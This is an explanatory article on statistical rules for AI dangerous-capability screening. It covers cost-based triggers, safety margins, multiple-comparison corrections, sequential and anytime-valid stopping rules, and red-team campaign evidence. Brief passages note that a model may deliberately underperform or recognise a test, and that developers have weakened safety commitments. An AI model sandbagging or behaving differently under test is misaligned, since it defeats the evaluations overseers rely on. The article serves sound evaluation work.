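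Statisticians draw this trade-off as a graph, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the sensitivity up the side. Each possible trigger is one point, and the points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the trigger is so high that nothing reaches it, and ends at the top right, where it is so low that the tester refers everything. In this example, the curve climbs steeply to a sensitivity of 84% at a false-alarm rate of 16%, then flattens. If the scores had nothing to do with danger, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and catching half the dangerous categories would mean flagging half the harmless ones too.

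The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous category scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 92% here and would be 50% for a useless sweep. Changing the trigger picks a different point on the curve, with fewer misses but more false alarms or the reverse, so the tester needs a better sweep to reduce both. To choose a trigger, the tester also needs to know the base rate of dangerous categories and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

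### A rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that a category is dangerous, given its sweep result. A deep test takes c days of testing and has a sensitivity of S. A miss causes a loss of L, which must also be expressed in days of testing so that it can be compared with c.

If the tester clears the category, the expected loss is p × L. If they refer it, they pay c for certain, and the danger gets through only if the deep test misses it too, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − S) × L. Referring is the cheaper choice when:

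c + p × (1 − S) × L < p × L

which simplifies to:

p > c / (S × L)

In the running example, a deep test takes 2 days and catches 90% of dangerous categories. If missing a dangerous category is as bad as losing 100 days of testing, the tester should refer any category whose chance of being dangerous is above 2 / (0.9 × 100), or about 2.2%. This formula makes deep tests look slightly better than they are, because it leaves out their false alarms and assumes that catching a danger avoids the whole loss.

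Doctors have had similar rules for decades. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) credit the approach to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out how probable a disease must be before the benefits of treatment outweigh its drawbacks.

The cut-off is easier to use as odds. The base rate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the cut-off of 2.2% is odds of about 1 to 44. The sweep therefore has to lower the odds of danger by a factor of 44/3, or about fifteen, before the tester can clear a category.

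The original sweep falls far short of that. Dangerous categories pass it 25% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time, so a pass cuts the odds of danger by a factor of only 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. A category that passes still has an 8.5% chance of being dangerous, nearly four times the cut-off. By this rule, the tester should run deep tests on categories whether or not they pass, which makes the sweep pointless. Similarly, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that a medical test is worth doing only if its result could change what the doctor does.

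The tester can fix this by lowering the trigger to a score of about 27. A harmless category is fifteen times as likely as a dangerous one to get exactly that score, which matches the cut-off. This trigger catches 99% of dangerous categories but also flags 63% of harmless ones, so the tester would refer 8.7 of the 12 categories on average. Deep tests on all of those would take 17 days, but the team has only eight. The formula assumes the tester can always add days, so a team with a fixed deadline also has to decide which referrals to test first.

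### How much depends on guesses

Nobody knows L or the base rate, so the table uses several guesses for them and shows the factor by which the sweep must cut the odds before the tester can clear a category.

| Loss from a miss | Cut-off | Base rate 5% | Base rate 25% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 11% | Already below the cut-off | 2.7 | 8 |
| 100 days | 2.2% | 2.3 | 15 | 44 |
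| 1,000 days | 0.22% | 24 | 150 | 450 |

A tester who thinks 5% of categories are dangerous and that missing one would lose 100 days could clear a category on the original sweep's result. One who thinks 50% are dangerous and that missing one would lose 1,000 days would need evidence almost 200 times as strong to clear it. They could agree about every test score and still disagree about what to do next, so it would help if testers published their guesses about the base rate and the loss along with the trigger.

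### How many clean tests are enough?

For a sweep that counts unsafe responses, the tester can turn the required factor into a number of tests. They first have to decide which failure rate is acceptable and which is dangerous. A clean run of n independent tests then multiplies the odds of danger by:

((1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this formula to work out which safety claims a clean result can support. Suppose that a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and the sweep runs 100 tests per category:

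- if "dangerous" means 5%, the result is (0.95/0.99)^100 ≈ 0.016, so a clean run cuts the odds about 62-fold
- if "dangerous" means 2%, the result is (0.98/0.99)^100 ≈ 0.36, so a clean run cuts the odds only 2.8-fold.

The fifteenfold cut requires at least 66 clean tests in the first case, which easily has enough, and 265 in the second, which has far too few. Both figures assume that the judge is always right and that the true rate is one of the two chosen values, so the real minimums are probably higher.

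A category can still pass a longer run with some failures. In 200 tests, a model with the acceptable failure rate of 1% would fail twice on average, and one with the dangerous rate of 5% would fail ten times. Three failures would still cut the odds that the model has the dangerous rate 27-fold, but four would cut them only fivefold, so four failures should trigger deeper testing. Tolerating a few failures makes sense for something like rude replies, but much less sense for working instructions for a nerve agent, because a single confirmed example proves that the model can produce them.

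When failures are rare, the number of tests needed becomes impractical. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks the two failure rates being compared are equally likely. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% then takes 915 tests with no failures, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

Kaur recommends more discriminating tests in such cases. In an invented example, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, and a second independent failure brings the total reduction to 81-fold. But if the attackers are skilled enough to break 85% of acceptable models too, one failed campaign cuts the odds only 1.5-fold. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains,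 because the attackers adapt each prompt to the last reply. To get a real percentage, testers would have to try the campaign on a model they know has the ability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result of doing so.

### Different triggers for different harms

A miss can be far worse in one category than in another, so a single trigger for the whole sweep is hard to defend. With the scores and 25% base rate used above, a loss of 20 days from a miss gives a trigger of 35, and a loss of 1,000 days gives a trigger of 15. A trigger of 15 would send 93% of harmless categories to deeper testing. For the most severe harms, this sweep therefore saves almost no work, and the tester might as well plan a deep test from the start. The sweep is most useful for harms that are serious but not catastrophic.

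In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a developer could keep triggers consistent across categories by first setting a limit on risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, then working out what level of ability in each category would exceed it. Otherwise, the developer might accidentally accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established fields usually have explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds.

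The limits must also account for how finely the developer divides the categories. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which hardly changed the total. If they had applied the combined limit to each danger separately, they would have tripled the permitted risk. A developer that splits biological risk into five categories and keeps the old limit for each would make the same mistake.

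There is also an upper cut-off, above which the developer does better to apply safeguards without a deep test, as OpenAI's committee can. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards are as bad as losing 50 days of testing. Applying safeguards untested then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 50 days, while a deep test has an expected loss of 2 + 10p days with the numbers above. The two are equal when p is 80%. If unnecessary safeguards are only as bad as losing 20 days, the cut-off falls to 60%. The categories that the original sweep flags have a 71% chance of being dangerous, so they would get a deep test in the first case and immediate safeguards in the second.

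*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same pair of cut-offs in medicine. The doctor rules out the disease in patients below the lower cut-off, starts treatment for those above the upper one, and tests only those in between.

### Safety margins

A trigger usually has to be some way below the score that corresponds to a capability threshold, partly because scores vary by chance. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of factory quality checks, shows that a process exactly at the required standard passes about half the time. Similarly, a tester who sets the trigger exactly at the capability threshold will clear about half of the models that have only just reached it.

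Suppose a model at the threshold would score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between runs. To clear such a model only 5% of the time, the tester needs a trigger 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 points lower, at about 63. If better tools might add 8 points, the trigger falls to 55. If the model might gain another 5 before the next round of tests, it falls to 50. Only the first adjustment is statistical, and the other two are judgements about attackers and future progress.

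Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already allow for progress between tests, and the company may adjust them if its "safety buffer" becomes too small. It also accepts that others may work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies, gave DeepMind only 50% on this point because the company didn't justify its claim that its own efforts were thorough enough.

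METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, would have a company publish two scores. The first is the score below which the company is confident that a model hasn't reached the capability threshold. The second is its best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. Anyone can then calculate the margin between them.

A margin also implies a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if the tester hasn't thought about it. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a formula for this. Under that formula, a factory that approves parts with up to a 5% chance of being faulty is treating the approval of a faulty part as 19 times as bad as throwing away a good one.

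The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies use a model's distance from a capability threshold to decide whether to test it more deeply. If the model is far below the threshold, a modest improvement may not call for deep testing, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put the model close. Near the threshold, a small improvement might matter. Many companies also decide in advance that a certain rise in score, or a certain length of time, will trigger fuller testing however far away the threshold seems. They may deliberately refer more models than necessary, because missing a model that needs deeper testing is worse than running an extra test.

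The Frontier Model Forum says that unexpectedly low scores may also deserve a closer look, because they can mean that the test is broken or the model is deliberately underperforming. A sensible trigger might therefore have two limits, one for worryingly high scores and one for implausibly low ones.

### Any indicator, or all of them?

Most sweeps have several tests for each category, and the tester needs a rule for combining them. METR's template uses an "any" rule, so a model that goes over the limit on even one benchmark gets the fuller tests. The table shows what happens with three independent indicators, each as good as the original sweep.

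| Refer the category if | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | A pass cuts the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only indicator is high | 75% | 10% | 3.6 |
| any of three is high | 98% | 27% | 47 |
| at least two of three are high | 84% | 3% | 6.2 |
| all three are high | 42% | 0.1% | 1.7 |

The "two of three" rule is better than a single indicator on both counts. But only the "any" rule reaches the fifteenfold cut, and it refers an average of 5.4 of the 12 categories, compared with 8.7 for the single score with a trigger of 27. The "all" rule is a poor choice for a sweep because it misses more than half of the dangerous categories. It might suit a decision such as cancelling a release, where a false alarm would be very harmful.

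Real indicators are seldom independent. Three multiple-choice biology tests may all measure the same textbook knowledge, and in the worst case their scores are perfectly correlated and the three provide no more information than one. The tester would learn more from three different kinds of evidence, such as a knowledge test, a practical task and a short session with an expert.

### A verdict of "undecided"

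Even with the "any" rule, the team in the example would usually refer more categories than the four it has time to examine. The referred categories it can't examine need a third verdict, "undecided", because their results were above the cut-off and it would be wrong to report them as cleared. A category also needs this verdict if its result means very little, perhaps because the model refused half the questions or recognised the test.

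Someone also has to decide beforehand how to treat a category that is still undecided at the deadline, or it may count as a pass by default. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it did so as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model could help people with a basic science background make weapons.

*do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for warning levels below the final threshold. With only one threshold, any gap in the evidence becomes a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. If there is also a lower warning level, partial evidence is enough to require action, and the developer has to justify doing nothing. The post also proposes that developers commit in advance to the margins that would trigger action, which would make it harder for them to explain away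 a bad result.

### Twelve chances of a false alarm

The more categories a sweep covers, the likelier it is to raise at least one false alarm. If all 12 categories are harmless and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

In many sciences, researchers correct for this by making each test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each category then has a false-alarm rate of 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%.

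Applying the correction to a sweep would be a serious mistake. With the bell curves used above, it raises the trigger from 46 to 56 and cuts the screen's sensitivity from 64% to 26%. This saves an average of 0.55 deep tests, or about one day, but makes the screen 38 percentage points more likely to miss each dangerous category. If the deep test has 90% sensitivity and each miss leads to a loss of 100 days, the correction loses an average of 34 days for every dangerous category.

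The risk of a miss grows with the number of categories, as the risk of a false alarm does, although people worry about misses less. If three categories are dangerous and the sweep catches each one 75% of the time, it has a 58% chance of missing at least one.

A correction for multiple comparisons makes sense when someone wants to announce a finding from the sweep alone. One alarm in 12 categories is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and a report that mentions the alarm should also give the number of categories tested. A deep test with new prompts avoids most of the problem, because an alarm caused by chance is unlikely to happen again.

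Frequent false alarms could still do harm if staff stop taking alarms seriously. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists this among the ways testing can fail. People facing a tight deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

### Simulating a threshold set too high

Most of Bova and colleagues' paper is about how long it takes testers to notice that AI systems have crossed a threshold. In their simulations, danger is a number from 0 to 10 that rises by one with each step of AI progress. The tests report the highest level of danger they find, so they can underestimate the actual level but never overestimate it. If the tests have a detection rate of k for each level and the systems have passed the threshold by x levels, the chance that nobody has noticed is e^(−kx).

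The threshold starts at 5. With weak but consistent tests, the testers miss the crossing in just under 10% of cases and otherwise take 1.5 steps on average to notice it. With tests four times as sensitive, they almost never miss it, and the delay is half a step.

Next, Bova and colleagues made the tests much worse above level 6, as might happen if nobody had time to build harder ones. The weak tests now missed the crossing about 40% of the time and the strong ones about 10%. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss rose above 80% for both kinds of test. Lowering the threshold instead made misses much less likely, because the systems then spent longer above it at levels where the tests still worked.

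A trigger's usefulness therefore depends on the tests around and above it. A developer that puts the trigger near the top of a benchmark, where nearly every new model gets close to full marks, may not notice when a model crosses it. If testers instead put all their effort into very hard tests, they learn little about how fast the danger is growing and may have no plan ready when a model crosses the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between harder tests and tests near the current level of ability.

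These results come from a deliberately simple model with no false alarms, so a lower threshold always looks better than it would in practice. Bova and colleagues also looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, but couldn't easily work out the detection rates of real tests from them.

### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

The cost-based rule needs a value for L, and many people would object to expressing thousands of deaths as a number of testing days. Koessler and colleagues say that it is very hard to decide how much risk is acceptable, partly because the decision involves judgements about the value of a life. Official limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, which suggests there is little agreement.

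Doctors face a similar problem, and Nixon and colleagues offer them a way to avoid it. They start from the probability of disease and ask how much worse a missed case would have to be than an unnecessary treatment to justify treating. If a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, treatment is worthwhile if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. The doctor only has to judge whether the ratio is above or below four, without estimating it exactly.

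The same method works for a sweep. With a trigger of 43, a category that scores just below it has about a 38% chance of being dangerous. Clearing that category makes sense only if a miss would be less bad than losing 2 / (0.9 × 0.38), or about six, days of testing. Hardly anyone would think so for biological weapons. A tester with no time for more deep tests might still use this trigger, but should then call the category undecided.

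Every trigger implies a value for L, even if no one chooses it explicitly. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to release a model.

### Can a weak score support a trigger?

Another objection is that test scores are too weakly related to real danger. The best evidence for this is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models did very well on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the people who used them completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

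A trigger based on those benchmarks would have sent the models for deeper testing, and the laboratory trial would then have found no significant benefit. In one sense, two-stage screening would have worked as intended, because the deeper test would have corrected the initial screen. But only nine people finished the main sequence, so the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The group with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis estimated the overall benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

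The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models had about four times the odds of a correct answer. On one virology test, they scored 28% on average, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. So whether the sweep leads to deeper testing may depend on the kind of task the tester chooses for it.

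The cost-based rule can account for a weak score. The less a score is related to danger, the less a low score reduces the odds of danger, and the more categories the tester should refer for deeper testing. If the score is worthless, the tester should ignore it and use the base rate. This objection therefore supports lower triggers. It is harder to find out how weak a score is, because that requires comparing it with deep tests, and trials like this one are rare.

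### Triggers that never fire

A developer that chooses its own trigger has a reason to set it high, since deeper testing costs money and may delay a release. It could also leave the trigger vague. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for saying that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biology without explaining what result would change its mind. One of those models, o3, had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of the four tests that OpenAI reported.

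Written policies have also tended to become weaker. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers repeatedly removed numbers from triggers and thresholds. One Google DeepMind threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, but its replacement referred only to "historical rates". Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

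AI models did much of the coding for this study, and no other person checked it independently. A weaker commitment isn't always worse, because a developer may have learned that the old number was meaningless. Still, a trigger without a number is much easier to explain away.

The usual remedy is to set the trigger before testing starts. Koessler and colleagues argue that this prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, publishing their methods and criteria before they collect data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and finds that the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent result.

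The Frontier Model Forum is more hesitant about preregistration. It accepts that preregistration reduces bias, but says it may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. That is a real difficulty, but it seems better to keep a public record of changes to the plan than to have no plan at all. A tester who replaces a broken test halfway through can say so and report the results under both the old rule and the new one.

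Setting a trigger early doesn't help if the trigger is too high. Koessler and colleagues warn that once a limit is in place, a company has more reason to produce low estimates of the risk, and a tester could lower them just by putting less effort into elicitation. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

A check that takes less work is to apply the proposed trigger to models that people already understand. If a model that later needed strong safeguards wouldn't have met the trigger, the trigger is too high. Developers could also train a model to have the dangerous ability, as Kaur's method requires, and see whether the sweep flags it. This takes some preparation, but they can do it before the new model is ready, when nobody is waiting for a release.

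## When can testing stop early?

The triggers above apply when the tester runs a set number of prompts and then looks at the result. Stopping sooner would free up time for deep tests, and if a model has failed four of its first ten prompts, another 90 are unlikely to change the verdict. But a tester who stops whenever the results look convincing will make far more mistakes than the usual formulas predict. Statisticians working on factories and clinical trials found rules for stopping early that avoid this problem, and researchers now apply some of them to AI models.

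### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a trial compares two drugs that are equally good. The researchers will announce a difference if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. If they look at the results once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. If they also look along the way and stop as soon as a result passes the 5% test, they give chance several opportunities to fool them. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the error grows:

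| Looks at the data, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Five looks at the data give a 14% chance of a false positive, rather than 25%, because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a simulation with the same result.

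Stopping a safety test early is more dangerous when the reason is that the results look safe. Suppose a tester plans to run a few hundred prompts but clears the category if the first 20 responses are safe. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing that early check, whereas the full test might have missed it only 1% of the time.

Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results partway through. Of the 38 with answers to a question about stopping, 22 had no stopping rule.

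### Double sampling in factories

The oldest solution is to allow one early look and set the rule for it in advance. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method, called double sampling, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector checks a small sample from a batch of parts. The inspector accepts the batch if the sample has very few defects and rejects it if the sample has many. If the number is in between, the inspector takes a second sample and decides based on the total defects in both.

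The same method works for a harm category. Suppose that a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is dangerous, and that the tester will tolerate a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 1%. (These tolerances depend on how bad each error is.) The following plan meets them:

- Run 120 prompts. Clear the category if there are no failures and refer it if there are four or more.
- If there are one, two or three failures, run another 120 prompts. Clear the category if the total is four or fewer, and refer it otherwise.

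A test with no early look needs 229 prompts to meet the same limits, and refers the category if there are five or more failures. The double sample can take up to 240 prompts, but averages 200 if the true failure rate is 1% and 137 if it is 5%.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea by making a decision after every item. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, tracks the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 1%.

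The score starts at 1. Each unsafe response multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each safe response multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The tester stops when the score reaches one of two limits:

- refer the category at (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate = 0.99/0.10 = 9.9
- clear the category at miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.01/0.90 ≈ 0.011.

The upper limit caps false alarms because any run that reaches it is at least 9.9 times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. If 99% of dangerous categories reach it, at most 99%/9.9 = 10% of acceptable ones can. The lower limit caps misses in the same way.

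Two failures at the start bring the score to 25, so the tester refers the category after two prompts. A category with no failures needs 110 safe responses before the tester can clear it, because 110 is the smallest n for which 0.9596^n is below 0.011. One failure cancels out about 39 safe responses, so a category with a single failure needs 149. The more safe responses the model has given, the more failures it takes to trigger a referral. Two failures are enough only if the model has given at most 22 safe responses by then, three if it has given at most 61, and four if at most 100.

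The table shows how the test performs at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of referral | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | under 0.1% | 115 |
| 1% | 6% | 166 |
| 2% | 38% | 208 |
| 3% | 80% | 162 |
| 5% | 99% | 68 |

Wald's test uses 28% fewer prompts on average than the fixed test of 229 when the failure rate is 1%, and 70% fewer when it is 5%. The 70% figure slightly overstates the advantage, because the fixed test can also stop at the fifth failure, when its verdict is settled. A model with a 5% failure rate reaches five failures after about 100 prompts. In Wald's test, each failure multiplies the score by five, so a score that crosses the upper limit usually lands well past it. This is why the false-alarm rate is 6%, below the permitted 10%.

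Categories with true rates between 1% and 5% are harder to judge. At 2%, the score drifts slowly, the test takes about three times as long as at 5%, and the odds of clearing or referring the category are close to even. This is expected, because the tester designed the test to clear most categories at 1% and refer nearly all at 5%, with no guarantee at 2%. If 2% would be unacceptable, the tester should use it as the dangerous rate and accept a much longer test.

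Wald's test also has no maximum length, and an unlucky run can go well past 229 prompts. A tester with a deadline therefore needs to cap the number of prompts. If a category reaches the cap without a decision, the tester should report it as undecided, because calling it cleared would raise the miss rate above 1%.

### Simon's design for cancer trials

Wald's test is hard to use when each result takes weeks to arrive, as in medicine. Many early cancer trials instead use a two-stage design that Richard Simon published in 1989. It resembles double sampling, except that the researchers can stop early only if the drug looks useless. They give the drug to a small group of patients, and if too few tumours shrink, they end the trial. Otherwise they recruit more patients and judge the drug by the combined results.

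Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*, list versions of the design for several sets of requirements. In one, a drug that shrinks 5% of tumours is not worth pursuing and one that shrinks 25% is. The researchers accept a 5% chance of pursuing a useless drug and a 20% chance of dropping a good one. Two versions meet these limits:

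| | Fewest patients on average | Smallest maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the first stage | 9 | 12 |
| Stop if the number of responses is | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of stopping early if the drug is useless | 63% | 54% |
| Patients in total if the trial continues | 17 | 16 |
| Pursue the drug if responses exceed | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of patients if the drug is useless | 12.0 | 13.8 |

The first version uses nearly two fewer patients than the second on average, but it may need one more. A tester likewise has to choose between finishing sooner on average and being sure to finish by the deadline.

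Simon's design could suit a test of dangerous ability in which every attempt is expensive, such as breaking into a simulated network. A "response" is a successful attack. If the first nine attempts all fail, the tester stops. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all nine 7.5% of the time (0.75^9), and over both stages the design misses such a model about 19% of the time. That miss rate may be tolerable when screening a cancer drug with many rivals, but it is probably too high when the ability could cause severe harm. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 20% to 10% raises the maximum number of attempts from 17 to 30.

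Mander and Thompson (2010), in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, objected that Simon's design uses more patients than necessary when a drug works, because the trial continues even after excellent early results. They added a second limit so that a trial could also stop early for success. They applied their version to a study of a sarcoma drug that had run four trials in parallel, each using Simon's design. If the observed response rates were the true ones, Simon's design would have needed 140 patients on average and theirs 98. The equivalent in AI testing is to refer a category as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without finishing the set.

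### A fixed number of looks

Larger trials often use group-sequential designs, in which researchers plan several looks at the data and use a significance level stricter than 5% at each one. Pocock's version uses the same level every time. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, that level is 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five, and 1.06% for ten. The researchers must decide the number of looks before they start.

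Pocock applied the five-look rule to data from a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That would be significant in a single test at the usual 5% threshold, but the five-look rule requires less than 1.58%, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

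Allowing testing to stop early requires stricter thresholds, and some researchers prefer to relax them by the final look. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* explains that an alternative design by O'Brien and Fleming makes the early looks very strict and the later ones looser. A kidney trial described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* used this design for three looks, with significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The last level is almost the ordinary 5%, and the design increased the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560.

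A tester with a five-day window could check the results each evening under either rule. A strict standard for stopping at the early checks seems better for clearing a category, because the first day's prompts may cover only part of it. The standard can be looser for referring a category, since a deep test will correct a false alarm.

### Betting against the model

All these rules need a plan. Testers often can't keep to one, perhaps because the company releases the model early or a server fails. Anytime-valid methods let testers check the data after every result and stop for any reason, including one nobody foresaw.

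The easiest way to understand them is as a series of bets. Imagine that someone claims a model fails at least 5% of the time, and a tester starts with $1 to bet against this claim. After each safe response, the tester's money grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042. After each failure, it shrinks to a fifth. If the failure rate really is 5%, the average result of one bet is:

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

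So the game is fair, and if the failure rate is higher, the tester loses on average. In either case, the tester can't expect to profit by choosing when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1 in 100. A tester who reaches $100 can therefore clear the category with a miss rate of at most 1%. This takes 112 safe responses in a row, slightly more than the 110 in Wald's test, which uses the same ratio inverted.

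If the test stops early when the tester has $40, the result is still evidence that the model fails less than 5% of the time. With a model that fails at least that often, the tester would reach $40 no more than 2.5% of the time. An ordinary test stopped halfway doesn't give this guarantee.

To refer categories as well, the tester bets a separate $1 against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. Each failure multiplies this money by five, and the tester refers the category when the total reaches $10, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

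### How much testing this saves on AI models

Reported savings are large, but they shrink when the tester needs a more precise score. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers applied Pocock's rule to existing results for 206 models that handle both images and text. They needed a fifth of the full set of questions to estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points either way, and about half to estimate it to within 1.5 points.

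Comparing two models was harder. When their scores differed by more than two points, the rule usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When the difference was less than 1.2 points, it typically used every question without reaching a decision. These close cases resemble the 2% failure rate in Wald's test. Arviv and colleagues also tried something close to a sweep, discarding any model clearly below 60 points and estimating the scores of the rest to within two points. This took 30% of the questions, compared with 50% when they estimated every model's score.

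UK AISI has a free tool, optstop, for the same purpose. It stops repeating a question once the model's behaviour on it is clear, and ends the whole test once the overall score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. The tool would have cut between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting, changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could cut more trials with graded marks than with pass or fail, because each graded answer carries more information.

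However, a model with a precise score may still be dangerous. After it repeatedly fails to produce something harmful, the estimate of its ability looks very precise, so a rule based on precision will stop testing just before a rare success might appear. As a safeguard, Pilditch designed optstop to multiply its uncertainty by five and keep testing when the measured success rate is below 1%. None of the nine main settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch checked the safeguard separately. In a simulation with pass-or-fail scores, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

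Kher and colleagues' method repeats the prompts with the most uncertain results. It gained little on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, partly because they aimed to count the prompts there on which a model behaves well more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini refused most of the requests more often than that, but confirming this took many repeats of each one, so the method kept repeating the same prompts even though their results were nearly certain.

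With the required refusal rate lowered to 80% or less, a few refusals were enough to settle most prompts, and the method needed 54–84% fewer responses. A threshold that low is useful for finding the worst prompts quickly, but it would be a poor safety standard, since a model could meet it while helping with a harmful request one time in five. The repeats also showed, with 90% probability, that for at least one of the 100 harmful requests, the model refused less than 2% of the time.

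*CELEUS* (2026) combines selective testing with anytime-valid ranges. It concentrates grading on the questions where an easily computed prediction of the model's score is most likely to be wrong, and uses the predictions for the rest. It reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer graded questions than other methods. But it needs the model's answers to every question before it starts, so it reduces grading but not model use. It would help a tester who is short of expert graders, but not one who keeps hitting a request cap.

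Early stopping can also reduce the number of prompts without saving much time. Ling and colleagues point out that a tester who waits for each result before choosing the next test can't run the tests in parallel. Software can send 229 prompts at once, and the results may all come back in minutes. In that case, stopping after 110 helps only if the tester pays per prompt or has a cap on prompts. Wald's test still works if the tester sends prompts in batches of 50 and checks the score after each batch, though it may slightly overshoot the stopping point. Early stopping probably saves the most time in long agent tasks and human grading, where each result takes hours.

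### Hunting for a weak spot

Human testers rarely work through a fixed list. They follow up on anything suspicious and stop when they have found a problem or run out of ideas. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, asked what someone testing this way can legitimately conclude.

A tester can bet against the claim that the model performs well enough on every kind of input that makes up at least 5% of the total. Before each test, the tester picks the kind of input that looks weakest and bets that the model will do badly on it. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, however the tester picks. The tester can therefore change targets after every result and reject the claim once the money has grown twentyfold, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim. The simplest version of the bet uses Wald's likelihood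 ratio.

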